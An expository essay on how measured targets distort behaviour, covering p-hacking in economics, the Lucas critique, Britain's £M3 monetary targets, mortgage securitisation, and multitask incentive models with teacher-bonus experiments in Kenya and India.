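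Another worry is that some diseases have only middling leads because no single gene matters much. But even among diseases for which scientists had found a strong gene by 2019, an early middling lead went with a longer delay. Scientists also tend to study a gene earlier if mice have it too, because mouse experiments are cheap, and the researchers used this tendency to estimate the effects another way. This approach gave far larger effects, a 60-point drop and a 16-year delay. However, its comparison group includes diseases whose breakthrough came before 2000, which probably exaggerates the harm of a middling lead relative to a poor one.

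All of this evidence comes from outside economics. The mechanism could plausibly operate there too, since economists also share published data and benefit from one another's discoveries. A well-documented American survey might draw them to a good question and away from a better one. But geneticists can eventually establish that one gene is a better drug target than another, while economists may never agree on which question was most worth studying.

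### The profession's own targets

Economists also have their own targets, the best known of which is statistical significance. A researcher divides an estimate by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, and by convention calls the result significant if the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96. If the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce such a ratio about 5% of the time. Significance is a rough proxy for a finding that isn't a fluke, but it becomes a target once journals prefer significant results.

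A researcher can get a statistically significant result by trying more than one analysis. If there is no real effect, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. Dropping a few observations or adding a control variable until the result becomes significant is called *p-hacking*. Researchers can do this unconsciously, and one who stops checking for mistakes as soon as the answer looks right is doing a mild version of it.

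If nobody cared about the threshold for statistical significance, ratios of estimate to standard error just above it should be about as common as those just below it. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, checked this with 21,740 tests from 684 articles in 25 leading economics journals. They compared four methods for estimating cause and effect, using ratios between 1.76 and 2.16.

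| Method | How it works | Significant results compared with insignificant ones near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Researchers decide by lottery who gets the treatment | Fewer |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just either side of a cut-off, such as a pass mark | 3% more |
| Instrumental variables | Uses an outside factor that affects who gets the treatment but not the outcome directly | 18% more |
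| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups | 25% more |

Some of the difference arises because the methods suit different subjects. Once Brodeur and colleagues controlled for field and journal, the gap between difference-in-differences and randomised trials was no longer statistically significant, but the gap for instrumental variables remained. Researchers who use instrumental variables must also pass a second threshold. By convention, the statistic measuring the strength of the outside factor should be at least 10, and values just above 10 were suspiciously common.

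Rounding could produce the same bunching. An estimate of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.0104 gives a ratio of 1.54, but if a journal prints them as 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio appears to be 2. Kranz and Pütz adjusted for this, and Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) say in a reply that the original results still held.

Bunching alone doesn't show whether journals reject insignificant results or authors never submit them. But the published articles had much the same pattern as their working papers, so most of the selection seems to happen before peer review.

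*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports reanalyses of 110 recent articles, 79 of them in economics. The number of published results jumped just past the significance threshold, but the number of reanalysed results did not. Of the economics estimates that were originally significant, 71% remained so, with the same sign, after teams made other reasonable choices with the same data. When the teams changed how the outcome was defined, for example by sorting a continuous measure into categories, only 45% did. The 45% figure rests on just 96 estimates, but it suggests that a finding can depend heavily on which version of the proxy the author picked.

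Universities use publication in the top five journals to decide whom to hire and promote, which makes it a different kind of target. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) counted the cause-and-effect claims in each paper. Papers with twice as many such claims were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to appear in the top five, against a base rate of 11.35%, and received 11% more citations. New ideas without a causal claim brought little or no reward and were sometimes associated with worse results. Linking previously unconnected topics helped mainly when the paper used causal methods. Better economists may write papers with more causal claims, so these results don't prove that the claims themselves win acceptance. But the results closely fit Akerlof's account, and they give an author with an original but descriptive paper good reason to doubt that it will be worth the effort.

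### Coming to want the metric

The economist described so far is strategic. She wants to understand poverty, but she tries to publish in a top-five journal because she also wants tenure. Once she has tenure, she should be free to return to the question she cares about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process that would prevent this.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough to their step counts. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than opera. Value capture happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Citation rates are among his examples. Using a number as a rough guide doesn't count as capture if the person keeps checking it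 against their fuller values and drops it when it misleads.

Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable because a clear number makes it easier to persuade others and themselves. A hiring committee needs only one sentence to defend a candidate who has two papers in top-five journals, whereas saying "her work changed how I think about debt" is likely to lead to an hour of discussion.

He uses his own career as an example. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he was so bored after years of writing for the metrics that he nearly left philosophy, and he recovered by ignoring them and following his curiosity. That is an anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how common value capture is among economists. But the idea could be tested by looking at what economists study after tenure. Their choice of topics should broaden if they chase highly ranked journals only for promotion, but stay much the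 same if they have come to value the ranking itself.

### Did demanding measurable evidence make economics more credible?

Defenders of hard methods argue, with good reason, that it is worth neglecting some questions to get answers that people can trust. Until a few decades ago, much empirical economics relied on correlations that a critic could explain in several ways. The "credibility revolution", a shift towards experiments and other designs that isolate cause and effect, gave economists a better way to settle arguments.

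Randomised trials in economics show little sign of p-hacking, and about half of them report no significant effect as their main result, which suggests that the profession does not publish only successes. Brodeur and colleagues also found less p-hacking in economics than earlier studies had found in political science and sociology. *Reproducibility and robustness* reports that, in a group of leading economics and political science journals, the share of papers that came with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. With those files, independent researchers could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time.

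Other results don't fit the reply well. Instrumental variables and difference-in-differences, two methods central to the credibility revolution, had the most bunching. Brodeur and colleagues found no improvement between 2005 and 2018, and no difference between the top five and other leading journals. The 2026 reanalyses covered only journals that enforce data sharing, so their success rates are probably higher than the field's average. More experienced teams found more results that failed, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some.

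Replication with new data is a harder test, and the result depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which went well beyond economics, applied thirteen definitions and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The spread of better methods is also hard to measure. *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (2024) counts papers that contain phrases such as "event study" or "external validity". Such counts can show that economists mention a method, but not that they use it well.

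The credibility revolution probably made answers to certain questions more reliable, most clearly where researchers could randomise. But even many excellent trials of school bonuses would not have warned anyone about the banks in 2007, so this improvement does little to answer Akerlof's complaint about the questions economists don't ask.

Akerlof proposes that journals and universities be much more tolerant in what they publish and reward. But committees find soft work harder to judge, and in his model with Michaillat, favouritism has more influence on who gets tenure when the evidence is unclear. Looser standards could therefore help the friends of whoever is already in charge. This risk would be smaller if soft research were easier to check, for instance if ethnographers deposited anonymised field notes as other economists now deposit their data.

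## Statistical relations that fail when policy relies on them

An estimate can hold up under every reanalysis and still mislead a government that acts on it, because it describes how people behaved under the rules of the time. When a new policy changes those rules, people sensibly change their behaviour, and the relation in the data changes even though nobody has cheated or misreported anything.

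### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s many economists thought a government could raise output by accepting somewhat higher inflation, because the two had risen together in the past. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas explained why that inference fails.

A small model contains most of the argument. Let $y$ be output, as a percentage above or below its normal level, $\pi$ inflation and $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expect:

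$$y = \theta(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. The number $\theta$ measures how strongly they respond.

Suppose inflation has varied randomly around 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. The data then follow $y = \theta\pi - 2\theta$, so an economist who plots output against inflation finds a straight line with slope $\theta$. The line implies that raising average inflation from 2% to 6% would raise output by $4\theta$, a permanent gain of 2% if $\theta$ is 0.5. But the $-2\theta$ came from people's expectations. Once they expect 6%, it becomes $-6\theta$, and output is $\theta(6-6) = 0$.

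The economist could not tell from the old data that the relation would fail once policy relied on it. More years of data would only make the estimate of $\theta$ more precise, and Lucas shows that adding past inflation rates to such an equation would not improve its fit.

The policy may also look successful for a while. If expected inflation closes half of its remaining gap with actual inflation each year, output is 2% above normal in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. A government that then wants to return to 2% inflation faces a similar sequence with output below normal, starting at about 2% below.

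Even the slope can change. In Lucas's fuller version, a seller sees the price in one market and has to guess how much of a rise is general inflation. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of relative prices, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and $\beta$ the seller's response to a price rise that is known to be specific to that market. Then

$$\theta = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

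If the two variances are equal, $\theta$ is half of $\beta$. If a new policy makes inflation erratic enough to triple $\sigma^2$, $\theta$ falls to a quarter of $\beta$, because sellers have learned that they can infer little about their own product from most price rises.

A fitted relation can also understate a policy's effect. Lucas examined estimates of how much the American investment tax credit, which let firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill, increased investment. The estimates assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy equipment now. For a credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as under that assumption, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the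 figure somewhat.

Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well. Forecasters ignored most data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent predictions had all missed in the same direction. These practices keep a forecast close to a drifting relation, but they don't help a minister predict the effects of an untried policy.

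### Why Britain chose £M3

Britain published its first monetary target in 1976, a year after Goodhart stated his law. The goal was lower inflation, and the main proxy was £M3, a measure of "broad money" that consists of cash held by the public and UK residents' sterling deposits at UK banks. "Narrow money", or M1, includes only cash and deposits that people can withdraw at once.

One attraction of £M3 was its place in the national accounts, as Fforde (1982), in *Setting monetary objectives*, explains. Fforde was a senior official at the Bank of England, the central bank. Leaving out some small items,

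$$\Delta \text{£M3} = \text{government borrowing} - \text{government debt sold outside the banks} + \text{bank lending} + \text{net inflows from abroad}.$$

If the government borrows £10 billion and sells £7 billion of bonds to the public, while bank lending grows by £5 billion and £1 billion flows abroad, £M3 grows by £7 billion. A target for £M3 therefore put pressure on the budget, bond sales and bank lending together, whereas narrow money had no such link to the budget.

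The other attraction was statistical, as studies of the 1960s had found fairly steady relations between broad money, national income and interest rates. These suggested that moderate changes in interest rates could control the money supply without the direct limits on bank lending then in force. This evidence helped to persuade the authorities to abolish the limits in 1971, and the relations broke down soon afterwards. Economists had estimated them while banks were rationing credit, and then used them to argue for ending the rationing. The episode fits Lucas's argument closely, although access to loans changed more than expectations of inflation did.

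Many economists attributed the breakdown to a one-off reform and expected the old relations to return. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, says that the targets never rested on an equation. Hotson, who joined the Bank as a junior economist in 1978, cites an internal study from 1977 that found no simple equation for the demand for broad money. He describes the targets as mainly a way to restrain government borrowing and to make ministers raise interest rates in time. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank, supported them for the second reason, though he didn't want a fixed long-run rule.

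Financial markets gave the government another reason to care about the money supply figures. *The Evolution of British Monetarism* (Davies, 2012) traces how City firms began to follow the money supply after 1968 because they believed that the IMF and the Bank of England took it seriously. If money grew too fast, the firms expected the authorities to raise interest rates, which would lower the price of government bonds. A figure showing rapid growth could therefore make it harder for the government to borrow, whether or not it predicted inflation.

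### The corset

The authorities also used a direct control on bank deposits, nicknamed the "corset", three times between 1973 and 1980. According to the Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), each bank had a permitted growth rate for its interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded it had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest, on a scale that rose from 5% to 50% of the excess. In the top band, a bank that took in another £1 had to deposit 50p of it with the Bank of England.

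Lending soon bypassed the control. Normally a bank funds a company's loan with somebody's deposit. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, a promise to pay a fixed sum a few months later. The bank guaranteed the bill, and an investor who might otherwise have made a deposit bought it. The bill was about as safe and easy to sell as a large bank deposit, but because the bank had taken no deposit, the transaction did not count towards the corset limit or £M3. Bills held outside the banks grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in mid-1980, then fell below £500 million after the corset ended.

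When Britain abolished its exchange controls in October 1979, residents could also place sterling with banks abroad, where the corset didn't apply. Banks had learned to anticipate the corset, too. Because each bank's limit depended on its recent deposits, a bank that expected the corset to return had a reason to build them up beforehand. In 1978 the authorities responded by basing the limits on a period that had already passed.

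Market analysts knew about the bills and often added them back to £M3. The authorities could have brought the bills into the corset, but the Bank thought this would push lending into forms that were harder to measure, such as loans between companies.

The corset ended in June 1980, and £M3 rose by more than 5% in the month to mid-July. The Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, had warned in his March Budget speech that £M3 would rise as the distortions unwound, and that this would not mean monetary conditions had changed (Hansard, 1980). The unwinding probably did raise £M3, but nobody could tell how much of the rise was old lending returning to the banks and how much was new lending.

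### A missed target and falling inflation

The same speech set the 1980/81 target for £M3 at annual growth of 7–11% over the 14 months from mid-February 1980, with the range to fall in steps to 4–8% by 1983/84. £M3 instead grew by about 17% between February and November. Howe put the underlying annual rate at about 20% after allowing for the corset (Hansard (1980), 11 December).

This figure alone would have justified higher interest rates. But industrial production was falling fast, unemployment was rising and the pound had climbed steeply. Fforde thought that forcing £M3 back into its range would have risked severe and immediate damage to the economy. The government cut its main interest rate from 17% to 16% in July and to 14% in November, even though it was still missing the target. Hotson recalls hearing that the Bank's governor, Gordon Richardson, justified this by saying that a person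 who sees frost on the trees while the garden thermometer shows a warm day will conclude that the thermometer is broken.

In the December debate a Conservative MP, David Knox, asked Howe whether money growth of 20% meant inflation of about 20% 18 to 30 months later. If it didn't, he suggested, the theory behind the policy was in doubt. Howe replied that one had to look at monetary growth over a long period. Inflation had peaked at 22% in May 1980. It fell to 13% by January 1981 and was below 10% by April 1982, 16 months after Knox's question.

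In October 1986 the governor of the Bank of England, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, reviewed the record of the targets in a lecture, which the Bank published as *Financial change and broad money*. The authorities had met only two of the last six annual targets for £M3, and one of those only after raising the range. They had been much more successful at reducing inflation, which was then about 3%, than at meeting the money targets that were supposed to control it. The 1987 Budget set no target for broad money.

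The fall in inflation is weak evidence that the targets worked, since they were mostly missed. Inflation also fell in other large economies, and cheaper imported commodities helped to lower it towards the end. In Britain the high pound and a deep recession probably caused much of the fall. Still, Fforde argued that the government could hardly have carried out such a tough policy without announcing a firm target at the start, because the alternative was to announce how much output and employment it was prepared to lose. On this view the target was useful as a public commitment even though £M3 was a poor guide to inflation.

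*Velocity*, the value of national income divided by the stock of money, describes the relation that failed. If velocity is steady, money growth of 10% goes with income growth of 10%. The velocity of broad money had mostly risen from the end of the war until 1979. From 1980 it fell by about 4% a year, so money growth of 10% went with income growth of about 6%. A target that assumed the old pattern would have been far too tight.

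### What broke the relation

Targeting itself, the simplest explanation and the one Goodhart's law suggests, can explain only part of the breakdown. The corset, a control on deposits, did lead borrowers to move to bills. But even at their peak the bills amounted to only around 5% of £M3, and most of that lending returned to the banks in 1980, so the move can't explain a fall in velocity that went on for another six years. The first breakdown also came after the reforms of 1971, several years before Britain published any monetary target.

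Germany and Switzerland also targeted money, with more success. This is further evidence that targeting alone did not destroy the relation in Britain, although the countries differed in other ways. Leigh-Pemberton suggested that German and Swiss targeting succeeded more partly because banks there already offered every kind of financial service, so they had felt less of the new competition that was breaking down barriers between British banks and other lenders.

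Deregulation explains more. After 1980 British banks moved into mortgages, and household debt rose from around 40% of annual income to almost 70%. A family that could now borrow cheaply against its house might keep more of its wealth in savings accounts. Households put much of this money in building societies (mutual savings and mortgage lenders), whose deposits £M3 excluded. The velocity of £M3 itself fell because companies and non-bank financial firms were borrowing more and holding more deposits at the same time. Such deposits can grow a lot without anyone planning to spend more. Interest rates that were high relative to inflation also made deposits more attractive, though these rates were not a result of deregulation.

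A third explanation, the *Barnett critique*, is that the fault lay in how statisticians calculated the money supply. The American economist William Barnett argued that the usual totals add together things that people use differently, which can make behaviour look unstable when it is not. A pound in cash and a pound in a high-interest account count equally in £M3, although people hold cash mainly to spend and keep money in such accounts largely to save.

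Barnett's alternative, the Divisia index, weights each kind of money by the interest people give up to hold it. Suppose a purely financial investment pays 10%. Cash pays nothing, so holding it costs 10% a year, while a savings account that pays 8% costs only 2%. A person with £50 in each gives up £5 a year on the cash and £1 on the account, so the account has a weight of one sixth. If the account then grows by 40% and the cash stays the same, the simple total rises by 20%. The Divisia index rises by about 7%, which is probably closer to the change in the money the person means to spend.

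In Britain, the share of the main London banks' deposits in accounts that paid no interest or required only seven days' notice fell from 71% in 1980 to 41% in 1985, as banks competed for savings with better rates. A Divisia index would have given less weight to part of the resulting growth in broad money. Using narrow money instead would not have avoided the problem, because its statistical relations also failed once banks began to pay interest on current accounts.

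But better weights can't solve the whole problem. An index still misses deposits that move abroad or turn into bills, unless statisticians include them. Access to a mortgage also changes how much money a family wants to hold, and that change is real however the money is added up. The most plausible account is that deregulation caused most of the breakdown in the relation, the crude totals exaggerated it, and the attempt to control deposits added a smaller distortion that happened to peak in the year of the most ambitious target.

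### When lenders stopped asking questions

The same mechanism can affect individual loans. When deciding on a mortgage, a bank can use "hard" information, such as a credit score, and "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant is about to lose their job. A statistical model of default usually includes only the hard information. It can still predict default well as long as loan officers use the soft information to turn people away.

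Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 20 have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. A careful lender talks to them all and lends only to the 80, so a model fitted to its records will correctly estimate a 5% default rate for its loans at this score. If the lender stops asking about jobs and lends to everyone, it can expect four defaults from the first group and six from the second, which doubles the default rate to 10% even though every credit score is accurate.

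Securitisation gave mortgage lenders a reason to stop asking applicants for information beyond their credit scores. A lender that securitises its mortgages sells them in bundles to investors, who see the credit scores but not the loan officer's notes. Suppose the extra questions cost £300 per applicant and avoid £1,000 in expected losses. A lender that keeps its loans gains £700 per applicant by asking them, but one that sells its loans at a price based only on the scores loses £300, because the investors benefit from the avoided losses.

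Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) tested this idea in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, using securitised American subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) from 1997 to 2006. Investors could see the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In the late 1990s these two facts explained less than a tenth of the variation in interest rates between loans, but by 2006 they explained nearly half. Lenders seem to have given less and less weight to anything investors couldn't see.

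Rajan, Seru and Vig found that interest rates became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The rates should have become better at this if the change had come from more informative credit scores, which reduce a lender's need for additional information.

They also fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised less, and it predicted too few defaults on later loans. Its errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom a loan officer's questions would have been most useful. Falling house prices may explain part of this, because borrowers with small down payments are the first to owe more than their house is worth. But falling prices can't explain the change in how lenders set interest rates, because lenders set those rates when they made the loans.

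None of this required anyone to falsify an application, although some people did. A regulator who used the old model to decide how much capital banks needed would have relied on an accurate description of a kind of lending that had largely stopped.

### What a structural model needs

Lucas's argument allows for models that stay accurate when policy changes. A *structural* model describes why people act as they do, using quantities that the policy doesn't alter, such as their tastes and the available technology. Economists can then use it to calculate how people's choices will change under the new rules. In the small model of inflation, this means calculating $\pi^e$ from the new policy instead of reading it off the old line. For average inflation of 6%, the structural model then correctly forecasts a gain of zero.

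Economists soon adapted their existing models so that people's expectations adjusted to each new policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two models of the American economy and simulated different constant rates of money growth. This took less work than building a new model, but it helps only if the remaining equations would stay the same under the new policy.

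That condition is hard to meet. Treating $\theta$ as fixed gives the right answer if only average inflation changes, but the wrong one if inflation also becomes more erratic. In the second case, the economist has to estimate $\beta$ and the two variances separately. Data from a period with a single policy can't show which quantities would stay fixed under another, so the best evidence comes from times and places where policy changed.

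The model also has to describe what people know and believe. Lucas expected good estimates for tax rules that were stable and well understood, and saw no reason to expect them for improvised, one-off measures. Britain's strategy of 1980 shows how hard it can be to judge what people believe. According to Hotson, the strategy drew partly on theories in which people adjust their expectations rationally to announced policy. In the small model, a promise of lower inflation that everyone believes doesn't reduce output, because $\pi^e$ falls together with $\pi$. But Britain had a severe recession. Perhaps people didn't believe the promise, or had already agreed their wages, or worked for exporters that the high pound was driving out of business. A structural model would give a different forecast for each of these cases.

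Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* takes up a deeper objection from work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, which showed that Lucas's own argument applies to the structural method too. The method typically compares one permanent policy with another, but people who have lived through several changes of policy will expect more of them and act on that expectation now. Grossman responds by modelling the government's choices as well. This may improve forecasts, but it leaves less room for advice, since a model that already predicts what the government will do has no obvious place for an adviser who wants a different policy.

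A structural model of mortgage lending would start from the lender's decision whether to ask questions. Using the £300 and £1,000 from the earlier example, it can predict that lenders will ask questions less often once they sell their loans. To predict how many more borrowers will default, it also needs the default rate among people whom careful lenders used to turn away. The old records don't contain this rate because those people never got a loan.

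## Why paying for measured work can crowd out the rest

Mortgage lenders who sold their loans asked applicants fewer questions, because investors paid for good credit scores but not for careful questioning. Employers can create the same problem. A university that wants good teaching but promotes lecturers only for their publications gives them a reason to spend less time on their students.

The best-known informal statement of the problem comes from management research. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 essay, observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such rewards can make sense because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at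 once.

Whether rewarding A is foolish depends on how much it reduces B. Economists have built models to work this out, and in *Incentives in Organizations*, Gibbons (1998) says some of them sharpen Kerr's argument.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and it underlies Akerlof's complaint about economics. They wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. Earlier models gave the worker a single task, and the main argument against a large bonus was that luck affects measured results, so the bonus makes the worker's income risky. That argument didn't explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well.

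In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort $e_1$ into one task and $e_2$ into another. The effort costs the worker $C(e_1,e_2)$ in time and fatigue, expressed in money, and is worth $B(e_1,e_2)$ to the employer. The employer can measure only task 1, and only with some luck mixed in, as $x = e_1 + \varepsilon$. Pay consists of a salary $s$ plus a bonus $b$ for each measured unit:

$$w = s + bx.$$

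The worker chooses the efforts that suit them best, given $b$. The employer anticipates this and picks the bonus that maximises the joint gain, which is $B$ minus $C$ minus the cost of the risk that the worker bears. The salary only determines how the two of them share that gain. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

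Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The denominator reflects the older argument about risk, in which $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of luck. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it.

The new element is $C_{12}$, which measures how much harder extra work on one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. If it is positive, the tasks draw on the same time and energy, and economists call them substitutes. The best bonus is then smaller than it would be for task 1 alone, and it shrinks further as task 2 becomes more valuable. If $C_{12}$ is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus is larger.

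### A teacher with two tasks

Suppose a teacher can work on arithmetic, which a test measures, and on curiosity, which it doesn't. Her effort costs her

$$C = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} + 0.5\,e_1 e_2.$$

The teacher also gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of either kind of teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that enjoyment of the work matters much more when a job has several tasks. A teacher who did only what the school paid for would never teach curiosity, so a bonus could not crowd it out.

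Without a bonus she works on each task until a little more would cost her as much as the satisfaction it brings:

$$e_1 + 0.5e_2 = 0.5, \qquad e_2 + 0.5e_1 = 0.5.$$

Both efforts are 1/3. If the school now pays a bonus of 0.5 per unit of arithmetic, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes 1, and the solution is $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 0$. She stops teaching curiosity even though she values it as much as before. After a full unit of arithmetic, the strain of even starting to teach curiosity would be 0.5 per unit, which cancels out the satisfaction.

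The school has gained 2/3 of a unit of arithmetic and lost 1/3 of a unit of curiosity, so before counting the cost of the bonus, it is worse off if a unit of curiosity is worth more than twice as much as a unit of arithmetic. Even if the school cut the teacher's salary until she was no better off than before, her total pay would rise by 1/6, so the bonus can be a mistake at a somewhat lower value of curiosity. A headteacher who looked at how hard the teacher works would think the bonus a success, because total effort has risen from 2/3 to 1.

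A smaller bonus does less damage, but each extra unit of arithmetic still reduces curiosity by half a unit. If luck plays no part, the best bonus equals the value of arithmetic minus half the value of curiosity. If arithmetic is worth 1 and curiosity is worth 1.6, the best bonus is 0.2, and a bonus of 0.5 would be slightly worse than none. If curiosity is instead worth 2, the best bonus is zero.

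For higher values the formula gives a negative bonus, which would mean fining the teacher for good arithmetic results. That isn't practical if she can freely lower the results, for instance by telling pupils to leave answers blank, so the school's best option is a fixed wage. This is true even if the arithmetic test is perfectly accurate. A ministry that responds to complaints about its bonus by improving the arithmetic test may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

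The result depends on the sign of the last term in the cost function. If the sign is reversed, so that lively arithmetic lessons make it easier to encourage curiosity, the same bonus raises effort on arithmetic from 1 to 5/3 and on curiosity from 1 to 4/3. People who argue about teacher bonuses often disagree about this sign, which only evidence can settle.

### When a fixed wage is best

In the extreme case, a worker cares only about their total working time, not how they divide it. Any bonus for one task then draws all their time away from an unrewarded one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of home renovation. Builders often finish late, which can be miserable for the family living there, yet contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. If a job done without any such care is worthless, the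 best contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model pays a fixed price, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Commercial contracts reward punctuality more often, which they suggest is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

A fixed wage works here only because they assume people will do some work willingly. Someone who disliked every minute of the job would do nothing for a fixed wage, and a bonus that distorts effort might then be better than none.

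The model fits several facts about how firms pay people. Managers of fast-food restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the chain's name, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. These facts don't prove the model, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention that punctuality clauses could also be missing because homeowners keep changing the design.

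Employers can also avoid the problem by dividing up the work. If one teacher takes basic skills and another takes discussion and writing, the school can pay the first teacher by results without drawing effort away from discussion and writing. In the model, the best division makes jobs differ as much as possible in how measurable they are, even if the workers are identical. That may be easier on a production line than in a primary school, where an arithmetic lesson might be a good time to encourage a child's curiosity.

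### How well a measure points at the goal

A measure can also mislead by rewarding useless effort. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the effect of luck, and its distortion, which is how much the mix of effort it rewards differs from the mix the employer wants.

Baker measures distortion as an angle, which Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, explain as follows. Let the list $f$ contain what a unit of each kind of effort adds to the goal, and the list $g$ what it adds to the measure. Each list is an arrow, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. If each kind of effort $a$ costs the worker $a^2/2$, the best bonus is

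$$b = \frac{|f|\,|g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2},$$

where $|f|$ and $|g|$ are the lengths of the arrows. At an angle of zero the measure rewards exactly the right mix. At 90 degrees a bonus achieves nothing, and the best one is zero.

Suppose a unit of proper teaching adds 1 to learning and 1 to the test score, while a unit of drilling in exam technique adds nothing to learning and 2 to the score. The angle θ between the effects on learning, (1, 0), and the effects on the score, (1, 2), is about 63 degrees. If luck plays no part, the best bonus is 0.2 per point. The teacher responds with 0.2 units of teaching and 0.4 units of drilling, so the score rises by 1 point, of which 0.8 comes from drilling. After subtracting the cost of her effort, the gain is a fifth of what the school could achieve by rewarding proper teaching directly. In general, this fraction is $\cos^2\theta$.

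The correlation between scores and learning in old data doesn't measure the angle. If teachers had no reason to drill their pupils, those with high scores had probably learned more, even if drilling would have been easy. This may be why some school systems test pupils but don't pay teachers by the results, an example of Baker's that Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss. They add that abolishing a bonus doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. If headteachers take high scores as a sign of talent, teachers may still drill their classes in the hope of promotion.

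### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated a programme that gave prizes to teachers in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity offered it to 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. Schools competed on their average result in the district exams, and the teachers in the winning schools received goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave a very low mark to anyone who missed the exam.

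By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the programme schools than in the others, enough to move an average pupil past about 9% of their classmates. But around two thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Pupils who missed it counted as scoring about 13 out of 100 on average, while those who sat it averaged 38. Getting one more pupil to pay the fee of about $2 and sit the exam therefore added around 25 points to that pupil's result. By comparison, the programme raised the scores of pupils who took the exam by less than 2 points each.

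Some of that smaller gain probably came from exam technique. Schools held more preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write in the answer. The charity also set its own exam, which had no link to the prizes. In the second year, when most of its questions required written answers, pupils in the programme schools did no better on it than pupils in the other schools. Teachers in the programme schools were absent about as often as those in the other schools, where the rate was around 20%, and set no more homework. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

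The evidence that the gains were confined to the rewarded exam is weaker than it seems, because the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues also couldn't rule out moderate gains in broader learning.

They also didn't find that the programme made anything worse. The dropout rate didn't rise, and scores on the unrewarded exam didn't fall. If exam preparation had competed with ordinary teaching, some harm should have shown up. Preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they may have taken up teachers' free time rather than pupils' lessons. The Kenyan programme is therefore a good example of a distorted measure, but it offers little evidence of crowding out.

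### Why India was different

A later experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much more encouraging results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) found that bonuses based on test scores raised results on questions that tested understanding as well as on more mechanical ones. Pupils also did better in subjects that earned no bonus. Schools in the bonus programme outperformed schools given extra resources of similar value, which suggests that the incentive mattered, not just the money.

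The gains were larger for pupils who spent longer in the programme. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school in schools that offered bonuses to individual teachers scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in the control schools.

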